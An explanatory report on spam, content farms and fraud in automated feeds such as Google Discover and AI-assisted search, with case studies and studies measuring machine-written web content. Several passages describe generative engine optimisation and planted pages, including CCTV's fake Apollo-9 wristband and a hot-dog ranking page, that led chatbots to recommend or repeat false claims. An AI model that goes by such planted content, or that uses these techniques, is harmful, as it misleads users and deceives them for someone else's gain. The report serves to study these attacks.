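# Low-Quality and Fraudulent Content in Automated, AI-Curated Information Feeds

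## How automated feeds are built and what pollutes them

An automated feed is a stream of articles or answers that software selects, ranks and often summarises for a reader, with no editor choosing each item. Google Discover, the personalised article feed in Google's mobile app and on Android phones, shows stories without the user searching for them. Search engines that put an AI-written answer above their links are also automated feeds, as are assistants such as ChatGPT when they search the web. All of them draw on pages that anyone can publish, and some people publish pages only so that the software will pick them. These pages also end up in the text used to train language models, the programs behind the assistants.

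To illustrate both routes, suppose a two-week-old website publishes an article about a £500 winter payment for pensioners that no government has announced. The article has a photograph, a date, a byline and many adverts.

### From the website to the reader

Google's guide to how Search works divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. No central registry of web pages exists, so a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) finds new addresses by following links from pages it has already visited or by reading a list that the site's owner submits. It then downloads each page and runs the page's code as a browser would. The download includes the page's text, images and links, along with the server's responses. The byline is part of that text, but nothing in the download establishes whether the named author exists or whether a person or a language model wrote the article.

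Some sites serve one page to the crawler and another to human visitors, a practice called cloaking. *Web Spam Taxonomy*, by the Stanford computer scientists Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, describes the two usual methods. The server either checks the visitor's network address against a list of addresses that search engines use, or reads the name the visiting program sends to identify itself.

Next, Google's software indexes the pages. It analyses their text, titles and images, groups pages with similar content, and chooses one page to represent each group. It also records signals such as each page's language, the country it concerns and how usable it is. Grouping exposes copies, because an article copied from a newspaper is grouped with the original. The pension article has no original, so this test can't distinguish it from a scoop.

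The page must then be eligible for the feed. Any indexed page is automatically eligible for Discover if it meets the content policies, according to Google's documentation as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Help Document Updated With E-A-T Mentions & More*. Under Google's *Discover content policies*, adverts may not exceed the content, previews may not promise details that the article lacks, and news sources should give dates, bylines and contact information. Software can check much of this from the page alone, and the pension article could pass because it describes the £500 that its preview promises. The article does breach the policies' ban on deceptive practices, but detecting this requires checking what the government has actually announced.

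A ranker orders the candidate pages. The oldest kind counts words. In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, a frequency of 0.2, and appears in 4 of the 40 documents in the collection, which gives it a rarity score of 10. Multiplying the two gives the page a score of 2 for the query "apple". A spammer who replaces six other words with "apple" doubles the score to 4. BM25, a widely used descendant of this formula, reduces the benefit of repeating a word and corrects for page length, but it still relies on matching words. An LLM ranker instead uses a language model to judge the pages and orders them accordingly. Search engines also use links as evidence, on the assumption that people link to pages they find important, and Google says its ranking uses hundreds of factors.

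Discover has no search query to work from, so it matches pages to a reader's interests. *Google Discover — Complete Technical Architecture*, an independent analysis of the Google app's code, lists image quality, freshness and past clicks among the inputs, though Google has not confirmed the list. Clicks don't show whether a story is true, and a story about a payment that doesn't exist may well draw more clicks than one about a real payment.

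A lack of site history holds back a two-week-old website less in Discover than in search. In December 2025, Andy Almeida of Google's Trust and Safety team showed a slide with the words "Minimal alignment to Search ranking". Almeida later explained that the Discover team wants to promote small publishers that rank poorly in search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Discover Minimally Aligned To Search Ranking* (2025), which relies on its writer's memory of the conversation. The writer suspected that this partly explains Discover's spam, which is plausible, but a remembered conversation is weak evidence for it.

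The last step is the summary. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that a search has just fetched. Google's 2026 guide for website owners also describes "query fan-out", in which the model turns one question into several. A question about a weedy lawn might also produce searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Discover has begun to summarise too. Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, described AI-written posts of about two sentences replacing publishers' links. One post grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez at a concert, although the stories took different angles. If the retrieved text includes the pension article and nothing contradicts it, the summary can repeat the claim without the cluttered page that might have made a reader suspicious.

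### From the website to the training corpus

Some large AI companies run their own crawlers for training data. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages that a small Californian nonprofit maintains. The nonprofit says its archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that more than 80% of the tokens (words and word fragments) used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came from Common Crawl.

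This crawler chooses websites mainly by the links that lead to them. It scores each site by harmonic centrality, which is the sum of 1/d over all other sites that link to it directly or through a chain, where d is the number of links in the shortest chain. A site with three direct linkers and ten more sites two steps away scores 3 + 10 × ½ = 8. A higher score makes a site more likely to enter a crawl and raises the number of pages the crawler takes from it. The two-week-old website scores close to zero, so the pension article could reach thousands of phones through Discover and never enter the archive. A spammer can get round this by buying an expired domain that other sites still link to.

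Common Crawl does little to judge what it collects. Its director told Baack that researchers may want the pages a curator would remove, so classifying content is up to the people who use the archive. Staff do watch for spam and intervene by hand, because networks of interlinked junk pages can trap the crawler and, if nobody notices, supply most of a crawl. Once a page is in a monthly archive, the copy can remain there after the website is gone.

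Developers then discard most of the pages, usually with a quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages so that only high-scoring ones enter the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a language model first learns. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, points out that these scores depend only on the text, not on clicks or site history. "Quality" here means predicted usefulness for training, so a fluent article about an imaginary payment can score well. Ignoring the website wastes information, because Ostendorff found that, across ten classifiers, between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores lay between websites rather than within them. The crawl itself does not favour better sites either. Across 5.7 million sites, the correlation between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a site and the share of its pages that passed a quality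 filter was −0.08.

### Spam, optimisation and scale

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the shaping of pages, by legitimate or deceptive means, so that search engines and feeds rank them higher. People disagree about when it becomes spam. Google defines spam in its policies as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into ranking content highly. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used a stricter definition, which counts anything that raises a page's rank without improving its true value. By that standard, most of the SEO industry at the time practised spamming.

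Generative engine optimisation (GEO) shapes web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of text used for this. A "retrieval booster" resembles the questions people are likely to ask, so that the search step fetches it. A "ranking shifter" changes how the model describes or orders the options after retrieval. Google advises website owners to ignore much of what consultants sell as GEO, such as cutting articles into small chunks for machines, and says that ordinary search engine optimisation (SEO) still works.

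A content farm is an operation that publishes pages in bulk mainly to earn advertising money or links. Google calls the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings "scaled content abuse." Its rule applies whether people or AI write the pages, and it also covers making a separate page for every variant of a question to catch the fan-out searches. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, notes that Google has never published a number of pages that triggers the rule, because the test is intent. That test is sensible for a human reviewer but awkward for software, since the downloaded page does not show the publisher's intent.

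### Machine-written, low-quality, fraudulent

People arguing publicly about "AI slop" tend to conflate three properties. Text is machine-written if a language model generated or substantially rewrote it. It is low-quality if it is thin, unoriginal or incoherent. A page is fraudulent if it deceives its readers for gain. Any of the three can occur without the others, as these invented examples show.

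| Machine-written | Low-quality | Fraudulent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A language model turns an official score sheet into an accurate match report |
| Yes | Yes | No | One of 5,000 vague guides to household cleaning, true as far as it goes |
| Yes | No | Yes | A clear, well-organised introduction to investing that leads to a fake broker |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The pension article, if a language model wrote it |
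| No | Yes | No | A freelancer's paraphrase of an encyclopaedia entry for a content farm |
| No | No | Yes | A carefully written imitation of a bank's help page, with a swindler's phone number |

The distinction matters most when someone proposes a remedy. An AI-text detector, which estimates from wording whether a text is machine-written, would flag the match report but pass the fake help page, and a quality classifier might pass both.

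### The money

Sites earn advertising money for each advert that a visitor loads. They can also sell links, because ranking systems count them, though Google permits paid links only if a tag in the page's code marks them as paid. Brands pay for promotion too. Wen and colleagues describe a chair maker that hires a generative engine optimization (GEO) firm to get its products into an AI assistant's answer. The reader asked for neutral advice and sees no advertising label. Scammers take money directly from visitors, for instance by posing as a company's customer support.

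What all four have in common is that income depends on attention while the main cost is making pages. The following figures are invented. A visit earns one cent in advertising. A freelancer charges $30 for an article, and a language model produces one for five cents, hosting included. The number of visits needed to break even is the cost of the page divided by the income per visit:

- freelancer: $30 ÷ $0.01 = 3,000 visits
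- language model: $0.05 ÷ $0.01 = 5 visits

A page on an obscure subject that gets 40 visits in its lifetime earns 40 cents. It loses $29.60 if a freelancer writes it and makes 35 cents if a machine does, so 100,000 such pages would lose $2.96 million with freelancers and make $35,000 with machines. Feeds also give each page a small chance of reaching a large audience. If one page in a thousand catches on and draws 50,000 visits, it earns $500, while the whole thousand cost $50 to produce by machine or $30,000 with freelancers. A scam that takes $200 from one visitor in 10,000 earns two cents a visit, which halves the number of visits needed to break even.

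The calculation leaves out the risk that Google removes the site, and it assumes that 100,000 new pages do not take visits from one another. Both would reduce the profit, but the main effect remains: it becomes profitable to target audiences too small to cover a writer's pay. This reasoning is older than language models. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, an essay on the manipulation of web content, already treated extra pages as free or nearly so. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina attributed the spread of spam farms, networks of sites built to link to one another, to the falling price of domain names and hosting. Readable prose was still expensive to produce.

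### From word lists to language models

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's 2004 taxonomy of web spam describes spammers who repeated keywords, pasted in whole dictionaries, stitched together sentences from other people's pages and hid the results in white text on a white background. It estimates that 10–15% of the web was spam, based on three hand-checked samples in which spam made up 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites. Search engines responded with link analysis. One 2004 method, summarised in Search Engine Watch's *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from fewer than 200 hand-checked sites and followed their links to other good pages. Spammers then turned to disguising copied text. *Why Doesnt My Google Homepage Dont Upload My Interest* (2022) is Google's own help text about Discover, altered by a synonym-swapping program so that Discover "takes a different arroyo" and looks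 for "a good friction match" with the reader's interests. Readers can easily spot such text, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made fluent text almost as easy to produce. *GEO* (2023) gave generative engine optimization its name and reported tests in which rewriting raised a source's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a policy on scaled content abuse, which replaced a rule based on whether content was automated. In May 2026, according to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, the company clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-written answers.

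### Kinds of evidence

Case reports can establish that a particular false story reached a feed, and often who profited, but not how common such stories are, because reporters look for striking cases. Researchers sample the crawlable web to estimate how much of it is machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) samples from Common Crawl, where 58% of the 194.9 billion page captures yielded enough text to analyse. To measure how much machine-written text people read, researchers use audience panels, which record what volunteers see, and audits, in which they query or scroll a feed themselves.

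Showing that a trick causes a page to rise requires a controlled experiment that changes one feature, holds the rest fixed, and compares the ranks. Most experiments on generative engine optimization (GEO) do this on a closed set of documents. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) instead presents a benchmark that uses pages for 80 fictional brands published on the open web, where conditions are harder to control.

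To study training data, researchers test filters by measuring how much junk a classifier removes and how much good text it also removes. They use mathematical models to predict what would happen to language models that learn from one another's output, given stated assumptions about how much human text remains in the mix. They also train real models on text that includes junk, synthetic or deliberately planted material and measure the damage, usually at a far smaller scale than commercial systems.

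## Case reports of spam and fraud in feeds

In autumn 2025, Google Discover showed British readers several stories much like the invented pension article in the previous section. By then, the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had spent almost two years tracing the people who run websites that publish such stories.

### Next's list of French sites

Manach works for Next, a French online outlet. Early in 2024 he began receiving Google Alerts, emails about new pages that match a chosen search, for articles on news sites he had never heard of. The journalists named on the articles turned out not to exist. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the sites published translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and AI paraphrases of other journalists' work. The sites paraphrased articles because Google may not group a reworded article with other copies.

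Manach's journalism students helped him search, and fact-checkers from the newspaper Libération joined later. The list grew quickly.

| Date | Sites on the list |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 75 |
| September 2024 | more than 250 |
| December 2024 | more than 500 |
| February 2025 | 1,000 |
| July 2025 | more than 4,000 |
| December 2025 | 8,900 |
| July 2026 | 15,000 in French, about 1,500 in English, several hundred in other languages |
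| November 2026 | 18,000 |

Manach gave most of these counts to Jordaan. The July 2025 figure comes from *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), an article in the British trade publication Press Gazette. The December 2025 figure comes from the slides *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025). The latest figure comes from *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, an article from the French media-criticism association Acrimed.

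The table may overstate how fast the sites multiplied. Manach looks up who registered a domain and which other sites share its advertising account, so identifying one operator can add dozens of sites to the count at once, some of which may be old. Counts also depend on definitions. By mid-2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 3,749 AI content farms in 16 languages, while Next had found four times as many in French alone.

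Manach relies on circumstantial evidence rather than AI-text detectors, which he says produce too many false positives and false negatives. He checks how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists anywhere else, which company appears in the site's legal notice, and whether the photographs are credited. He also looks for formulaic layouts, such as a list of frequently asked questions under every story. Publishing volume can be strong evidence. One supposed journalist published 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story, which no one could do by hand. A formulaic layout proves little, and a LinkedIn profile doesn't prove that an author exists, because some operators now create profiles for invented staff.

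The list's error rate is unknown. Manach keeps the full list secret because operators move to new addresses when someone exposes them, and Waugh saw several of the sites only under a non-disclosure agreement. Next offers a free browser extension that warns visitors when they open a listed site, so outsiders can check individual classifications, but not easily the whole list.

Next's list covers sites whose articles are largely or entirely AI-generated and went online with little or no human checking, according to the definition that Acrimed quotes. It leaves out newsrooms where journalists use AI to polish headlines or translate. The looser definition in the December 2025 slides covers sites generated "wholly or partly" by AI. A site can meet the definition Acrimed quotes openly, so being on the list does not in itself mean fraud. Acrimed describes digne-infos.fr, which covers Digne-les-Bains,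 a southern French town of 18,000 people. The site admits in its legal notice that a program writes the articles, that nobody reads them before publication and that the photographs do not show the events. Few readers open a legal notice, so the disclosure may not help them much, but publishing under these terms is different from inventing a reporter.

### How the French operators earn money

Most of the operators are SEO professionals. Some sell links, and others want advertising income from Discover's readers. Google's own AdSense service places many of the adverts. Many of the sites probably exist to sell links, because only 251 of the 8,900 (under 3%) had appeared among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most. Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 publishers, mostly one-person or very small businesses, had launched more than three-quarters of the sites, and that about 100 of them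 ran more than 20 sites each.

To reach Discover, operators typically revive expired domain names that Google already recognizes, write about whatever is trending on social networks, and generate early clicks to make a story look popular, a step they call the "spark". Manach attributes France's head start to early practitioners who sold video tutorials on the method in 2023 and 2024.

According to Manach, two publishers earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site. His explanation is that readers stayed longer on a deceptive article to scrutinise it and write complaints, and Google's software treated the extra time as a sign of interest. Manach's word is the only support for the sum, but the mechanism is plausible for any ranker that learns from behaviour, since the time readers spend on a page does not show why they stayed.

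In France, Discover recommended stories claiming that banknotes would disappear in October 2025, that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine, and that a 25,000-year-old pyramid lay under a mountain. Manach thinks some operators lie deliberately and others publish whatever false stories their language model generates. Human journalists elsewhere repeated one false story, about annual inspections for cars more than ten years old, so a reader who looked for a second source would have found one.

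About 15.7 million people in France visited at least one of the measured sites in October 2025, according to Krug and Manach. Not all the publishers are obscure. Of the nine French sites that Google removed from Discover in November 2026, eight belonged to the magazine group Reworld Media or to a subcontractor of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of Next's reporting.

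### Invented rules for British readers

Malcolm Coles, a consultant who helps publishers find readers, uncovered the British cases using Marfeel and Newzdash, two commercial tools that estimate which stories Discover is showing and how widely. He found false but official-sounding news among the most widely shown stories. *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* (Waugh, 2025) reported an estimate of 41 million views for "Driving Licence Update: New Rules for Over-62s Starting 22 September 2025" and more than 10 million for two stories about a higher state pension age.

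Two weeks later, the leading story was "Free TV Licence for UK Over-60s – How to Apply Under New Rules", which the tools showed as visible to 2.95 million people. There were no such plans. The story came from a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject". In *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings*, Waugh (2025) found similar articles, including one with 1.85 million views about changes to bus passes, on sites named after an events business, a lapsed project and a school. Coles believes spammers had bought the abandoned domains.

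These stories are clearly false, but the figures for their reach are much less certain. Discover personalises its feed, so no outside tool can capture all of it. Coles called the tools imperfect but said he had never known them to overestimate. If the driving-licence estimate were accurate, Discover would have shown the story to more than half the country. Visibility also measures only how many people could see a headline in the app, not how many opened the article or believed it.

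The evidence on authorship is weaker. The detector Pangram classified the TV licence article as fully AI-generated, but this is one classifier's result for one text. Nobody has named the operators, though Manach suspects they are French publishers who found their home market overcrowded.

According to Waugh, the false claims also appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. A search for the bus-pass changes brought up dozens of sites with the same invented story. A model that checks for agreement among the pages it retrieves could easily mistake that repetition for confirmation.

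Google first replied that its systems kept "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover and kept Search "99% spam-free", but it gave no percentage for Discover. A percentage of pages would not show how many people see spam anyway, because a filter can stop 99 spam articles in 100 and still let through the one that reaches millions. In November the company told Waugh that it was "actively working on a fix" for this type of spam. Google also has a financial interest in Discover, because every sixth item is a sponsored post whose revenue goes to the company.

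### Pushpaganda

The British sites seem to have been run only for advertising money. The Hacker News (2026) reported that an operation disclosed in April 2026 used the feed to set up scams that continued after readers left the page. The security company HUMAN named the operation Pushpaganda because it depended on push notifications.

*Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, published by HUMAN and written by Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues, traces an operation that placed deceptive stories in Google's Discover feed to 113 domains. The operators used AI to make eye-catching articles and images, with claims such as "$1390 IRS Deposit Approved" or a $100 smartphone with an impossibly good camera. Discover showed these stories on Android phones and in new Chrome tabs. Readers who tapped one were asked to allow notifications from the site, and many people accept such requests just to get to the article.

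From then on the site could send messages straight to the device, where ordinary ad blockers do not stop them. The messages were unrelated to the original story. Some were fake arrest warrants, some imitated a missed call from "Mom", and others announced bank deposits or tax reviews. Tapping one opened another site in the network, which asked for permission to send more notifications. Buttons with labels such as "Claim Now" opened more pages, while the tabs left behind cycled through the operators' sites and loaded adverts. Some of those adverts used deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of celebrities and medical professionals.

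HUMAN counted about 240 million bid requests from these domains in the operation's peak week. A bid request offers an advertising slot to potential buyers as a page loads. One visitor can trigger many requests, and the cycling tabs were designed to trigger more, so the count gives little idea of how many victims there were. Abel and colleagues report neither a number of victims nor an estimate of losses.

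HUMAN also does not know how the stories got into Discover. Early in its report, the company credits "advanced SEO techniques", but it later says it is unsure whether the operators used them or bought the placements. The remedy depends on the answer, because paid placements would point to a failure in checking advertisers rather than in ranking. HUMAN sells protection against this kind of fraud and has an interest in making it look alarming, but it published details of the scripts and sample notifications, and gave Google the full list of domains. Google confirmed that it had deployed a fix.

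This is the clearest fraud among the Discover cases. The evidence that the articles were machine-written is weaker, since the report cites only "hallmarks" of AI in many of the headlines and images. Hand-written stories would have deceived victims just as well.

### Brown Brothers Media

After the British cases, Coles suggested that Discover go back to showing only trusted publishers' domains, or filter much more strictly. However, a content farm can buy a trusted domain. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigates a company that did so on a large scale.

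Brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown own Brown Brothers Media. The company began in the early 2020s with a few brands, several of them the brothers' own, such as Ideapod and Hack Spirit. As it automated its writing, it bought more sites, from established news outlets to hobby blogs, according to *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In that investigation, which the technology site Futurism published in September 2026, Harrison Dupré counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the network. Former insiders said the company had dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024.

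The reporters found plagiarism, invented first-hand accounts and authors with fraudulent credentials. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Space Daily, a space news site the company had acquired, published articles under the name of a NASA engineer who does not exist. A false credential like this deceives readers even when the article is accurate, and it supplies the sort of byline that Google's policies ask for.

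The company said in a 2025 press release that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot easily verify. The evidence of where the traffic came from is a little better. Most of it seemed to come from Google, and the reporters published screenshots in which three of the company's titles (VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily) led the "For You" page of Google News, often with slight variations on one story. That page is personalised, though, so people who have spent months reading a company's articles may well see more of them than others do.

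According to Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, the company started deleting large amounts of content when Futurism began asking questions. Google gave a generic comment and did not seem to take any lasting action until the investigation appeared. By the end of September, the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

*Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* (Waugh, February 2026) reports that the SEO agency Clickout Media took over three gaming sites, The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider, and replaced staff with AI writers given false photographs and biographies. Up to 20 people lost their jobs as a result. Videogamer's staff said the new owner had begun by filling the sites with AI-written stories about casinos. A site's reputation is a poor guide to its current quality once the staff who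 earned it have left.

### The wristband that did not exist

AI assistants are a different target because a spammer can succeed without any reader opening the page. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demonstrated this on 15 March 2026 on its annual consumer-rights programme, the 315 Gala. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider acting at CCTV's request bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on an ordinary shopping platform and used it to promote an imaginary smart wristband, the Apollo-9. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) attributes the wristband's invention to the broadcaster's reporters.

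Within hours the software had produced and published online specifications, reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by fictional experts. The specifications were deliberately absurd. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) mentions "black hole-level battery life" and "quantum-entanglement sensors", which one chatbot repeated to users. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* reports that two models listed the Apollo-9 prominently when asked to recommend smart health bracelets. The result is more impressive because the request did not mention the brand and real manufacturers compete for the same recommendation.

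The programme did not name the chatbots, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes, so nobody can repeat the test on the same systems. It also had no comparison, such as a second imaginary wristband with a single plain web page, so it cannot show how much the large number of reviews contributed to the result.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology reporter who, as a stunt, spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the reporter in first place. The page was entirely false, but in less than 24 hours leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were repeating it. The case suggests that a single page can be enough to get chatbots to repeat false claims when nobody else has written on the subject.

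The assistants almost certainly found the text through a live search (RAG), because developers do not normally retrain a large model within a day of a page's appearance. Removing the page or ranking it lower could then change the answer without any change to the model. Schneier, however, calls what happened poisoning of training data, and much of the coverage from China calls it data poisoning.

CCTV's investigation also found companies using GEO to publish promotional articles in bulk and so manipulate what AI systems retrieve, according to Cheng. City News Service describes businesses that specialise in such publishing. The next day, the market regulator promised rigorous investigations, but that promise covered everything in the programme, including food safety, according to Zhang (2026) in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*. It is not known how many real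 products have been recommended because of planted reviews.

### Errors that the curator introduces

A feed can mislead readers even when every publisher in it is honest. In late 2025 Google began testing AI-written headlines in Discover, and in January 2026 it told the technology site The Verge that it would keep them. The headlines appear on "trending topics", which are stories that several outlets have covered. Google's software writes each headline from the combined coverage instead of using an outlet's own. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) reports that the results are often awkward or confusing and sometimes wrong.

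The card's layout makes matters worse because it looks much like an ordinary news item and carries a photograph from the first outlet on its list. The differences are small. The card shows up to three outlets' icons with a label such as "Android Authority +11", and it has no Follow button. Tapping the headline opens an AI summary, while tapping the photograph opens the outlet's article. A reader who notices a mistake is therefore likely to blame a publisher that neither wrote nor approved the title.

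Google defended the feature by saying that it had been good for "user satisfaction". That may be true, but satisfaction does not measure accuracy, because a reader who never opens the article cannot discover that its headline was wrong. Some of the generated titles would presumably break Google's own rule against misleading previews. Android Authority says that "many" of the titles are poor but does not give a count.

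Google has tried something similar in Search. A spokesperson told the Columbia Journalism Review that a small experiment had used a language model to write headlines from a page's text, so that titles would better match the reader's query. The company had no plans to roll it out.

Older cases show that feeds can go wrong without Google or language models. In 2020, Microsoft's news portal MSN dismissed the journalists who vetted its content. It later syndicated large numbers of sloppy articles, some about Bigfoot and mermaids, and deleted them only after reporters pointed them out, according to an account that Nieman Lab quoted by September 2024. The Bigfoot articles came from publishers that MSN itself was distributing, so the weakness was the lack of editors. MSN remains a target, and the "journalist" with 500 articles a day was aiming at both MSN and Discover.

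Google News had similar problems by April 2024. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* describes a site whose listed author published more than 40 articles in 24 hours. One article closely followed another outlet's piece about Star Wars but called its readers "war of stars fans". Google replied that it did not focus on whether a person or an AI had written an article, but this one was an obvious copy in either case.

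### From cases to rates

All these investigators looked where they expected to find abuse. Coles read the top of the rankings, Manach followed known operators to their other sites, and CCTV created its own example. Targeted searches like these are good at uncovering methods that would be hard to detect in a random sample of pages, such as the shared advertising accounts, notification prompts and purchased reputations. A single confirmed case also refutes the claim that a feed's filters stop everything.

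None of the cases supplies the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The TV licence story was visible to perhaps 2.95 million people, but the significance of that figure depends on whether Discover showed British readers two false stories that week or a hundred. The reported cases may not exaggerate the problem, even though they are the striking ones. Reporters catch the operators who grow large or careless, but they would probably miss a plausible lie on a small site, seen by a few thousand people who never check it.

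## Samples of the web: how much of it is machine-written

To estimate how much of the web is machine-written, researchers take random pages or sites from a web archive and run an AI-text detector on them. Five studies published in 2026 did this, and their headline figures range from 10% to about 50%. Much of the disagreement arises because they count different things.

### Five studies

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses the largest sample, which covers pages in every language. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

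Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported a much lower figure for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. They also used Common Crawl, but only its English pages. In July 2026, 10% of these pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

Graphite, which advises clients on search marketing, counted only new articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It found that 36% were mainly machine-written a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share then stayed close to half for five quarters, up to March 2026.

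In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested pages from new websites with an AI-text detector. They used the longest paragraph from the earliest copy of each page in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves web pages. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, used a stricter test that required most of a site's prose to be machine-written. They started with 1.3 million sites but could classify only the 117,069 that had at least 15 pages of suitable English prose. Of these, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. The paper's headline figure of 20.9% covers only the fewer than 3,000 sites that first appear in the sample in 2026. He and Govindan also sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing and found that 13.6% of the classifiable sites in the results were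 mostly machine-written.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 5.1 million Common Crawl pages, all languages, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text | About 24% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 Common Crawl pages, English, 2021–2026 | Open Pangram | All English pages | 10% in July 2026 |
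| Graphite | 55,400 Common Crawl articles, English, 2020–2026 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, averaged | New articles | About 50% since early 2025 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Monthly Internet Archive samples, English, 2022–2025 | Pangram v3 | New websites | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 Common Crawl sites, English, 2020–2026 | Binoculars | Sites, by most of their prose | 7.3% overall, 20.9% of those new in 2026 |
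| He and Govindan | 18,169 sites from Bing results, English, 2025 | Binoculars | Sites, by most of their prose | 13.6% |

Totals can differ enormously depending on whether a study counts sites or pages. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts between them. This operator would add 18 to a count of sites but could add more than 290,000 to a count of pages.

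The studies also define "machine-written" differently. *The uneven rise* and the Pew essay include text that a person wrote and a language model then edited. He and Govindan wanted to exclude sites with such text. To test whether their method did so, they had language models polish the pages of 328 human-written sites, and the method flagged no more than three.

### How AI-text detectors work

The two detectors that matter most here, Binoculars and Pangram, work on different principles. Binoculars needs no examples of machine-written text. It uses two similar language models to measure how predictable a passage is. A model estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it. Text made of likely words has low perplexity, the standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, and language models tend to produce such text.

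But perplexity also depends on the subject. An article about an obscure sport will contain surprising words whoever wrote it. Binoculars corrects for this by dividing the perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions for the same passage are under the other model. A low ratio means the text is more predictable than expected for its subject, which suggests that a machine wrote it. He and Govindan classify a single page as machine-written if it scores below 0.902.

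Pangram is a supervised classifier. Its developers use labelled examples to train it to distinguish between human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. The free version, Open Pangram, is a small language model retrained for this task. Such a classifier can pick up patterns much subtler than frequent use of the word "delve", but it may miss text from models whose writing differs from its training examples. Dolezal and colleagues found that the commercial version failed to detect text from two old OpenAI models.

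A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written texts it does not flag, so a specificity of 99% means a false-positive rate of 1%. Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate by running the detector on pages from before ChatGPT. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled collection of machine-written pages from the web. Researchers instead test detectors on texts generated for the purpose.

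Both rates vary with the text. Short passages give a detector little evidence, and Binoculars flagged 35% of human texts of up to ten words in tests by Dolezal and colleagues. Detectors can also misclassify famous texts. He and Govindan's method classified htmlbible.com as machine-written because the Bible is in language models' training data, which makes its text highly predictable to them. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Hardly any of these can have been machine-written. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from those years. Open Pangram's false alarms clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

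New language models cause the opposite error, where machine-written pages pass as human. In April 2025, He and Govindan built test sites with an AI tool from the website company Wix, and their method recognised nearly all of them. Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, and the method recognised none of the 67 sites built with the new version. The median page scored 0.97 on Binoculars, up from 0.86, which put it on the human side of the cut-off.

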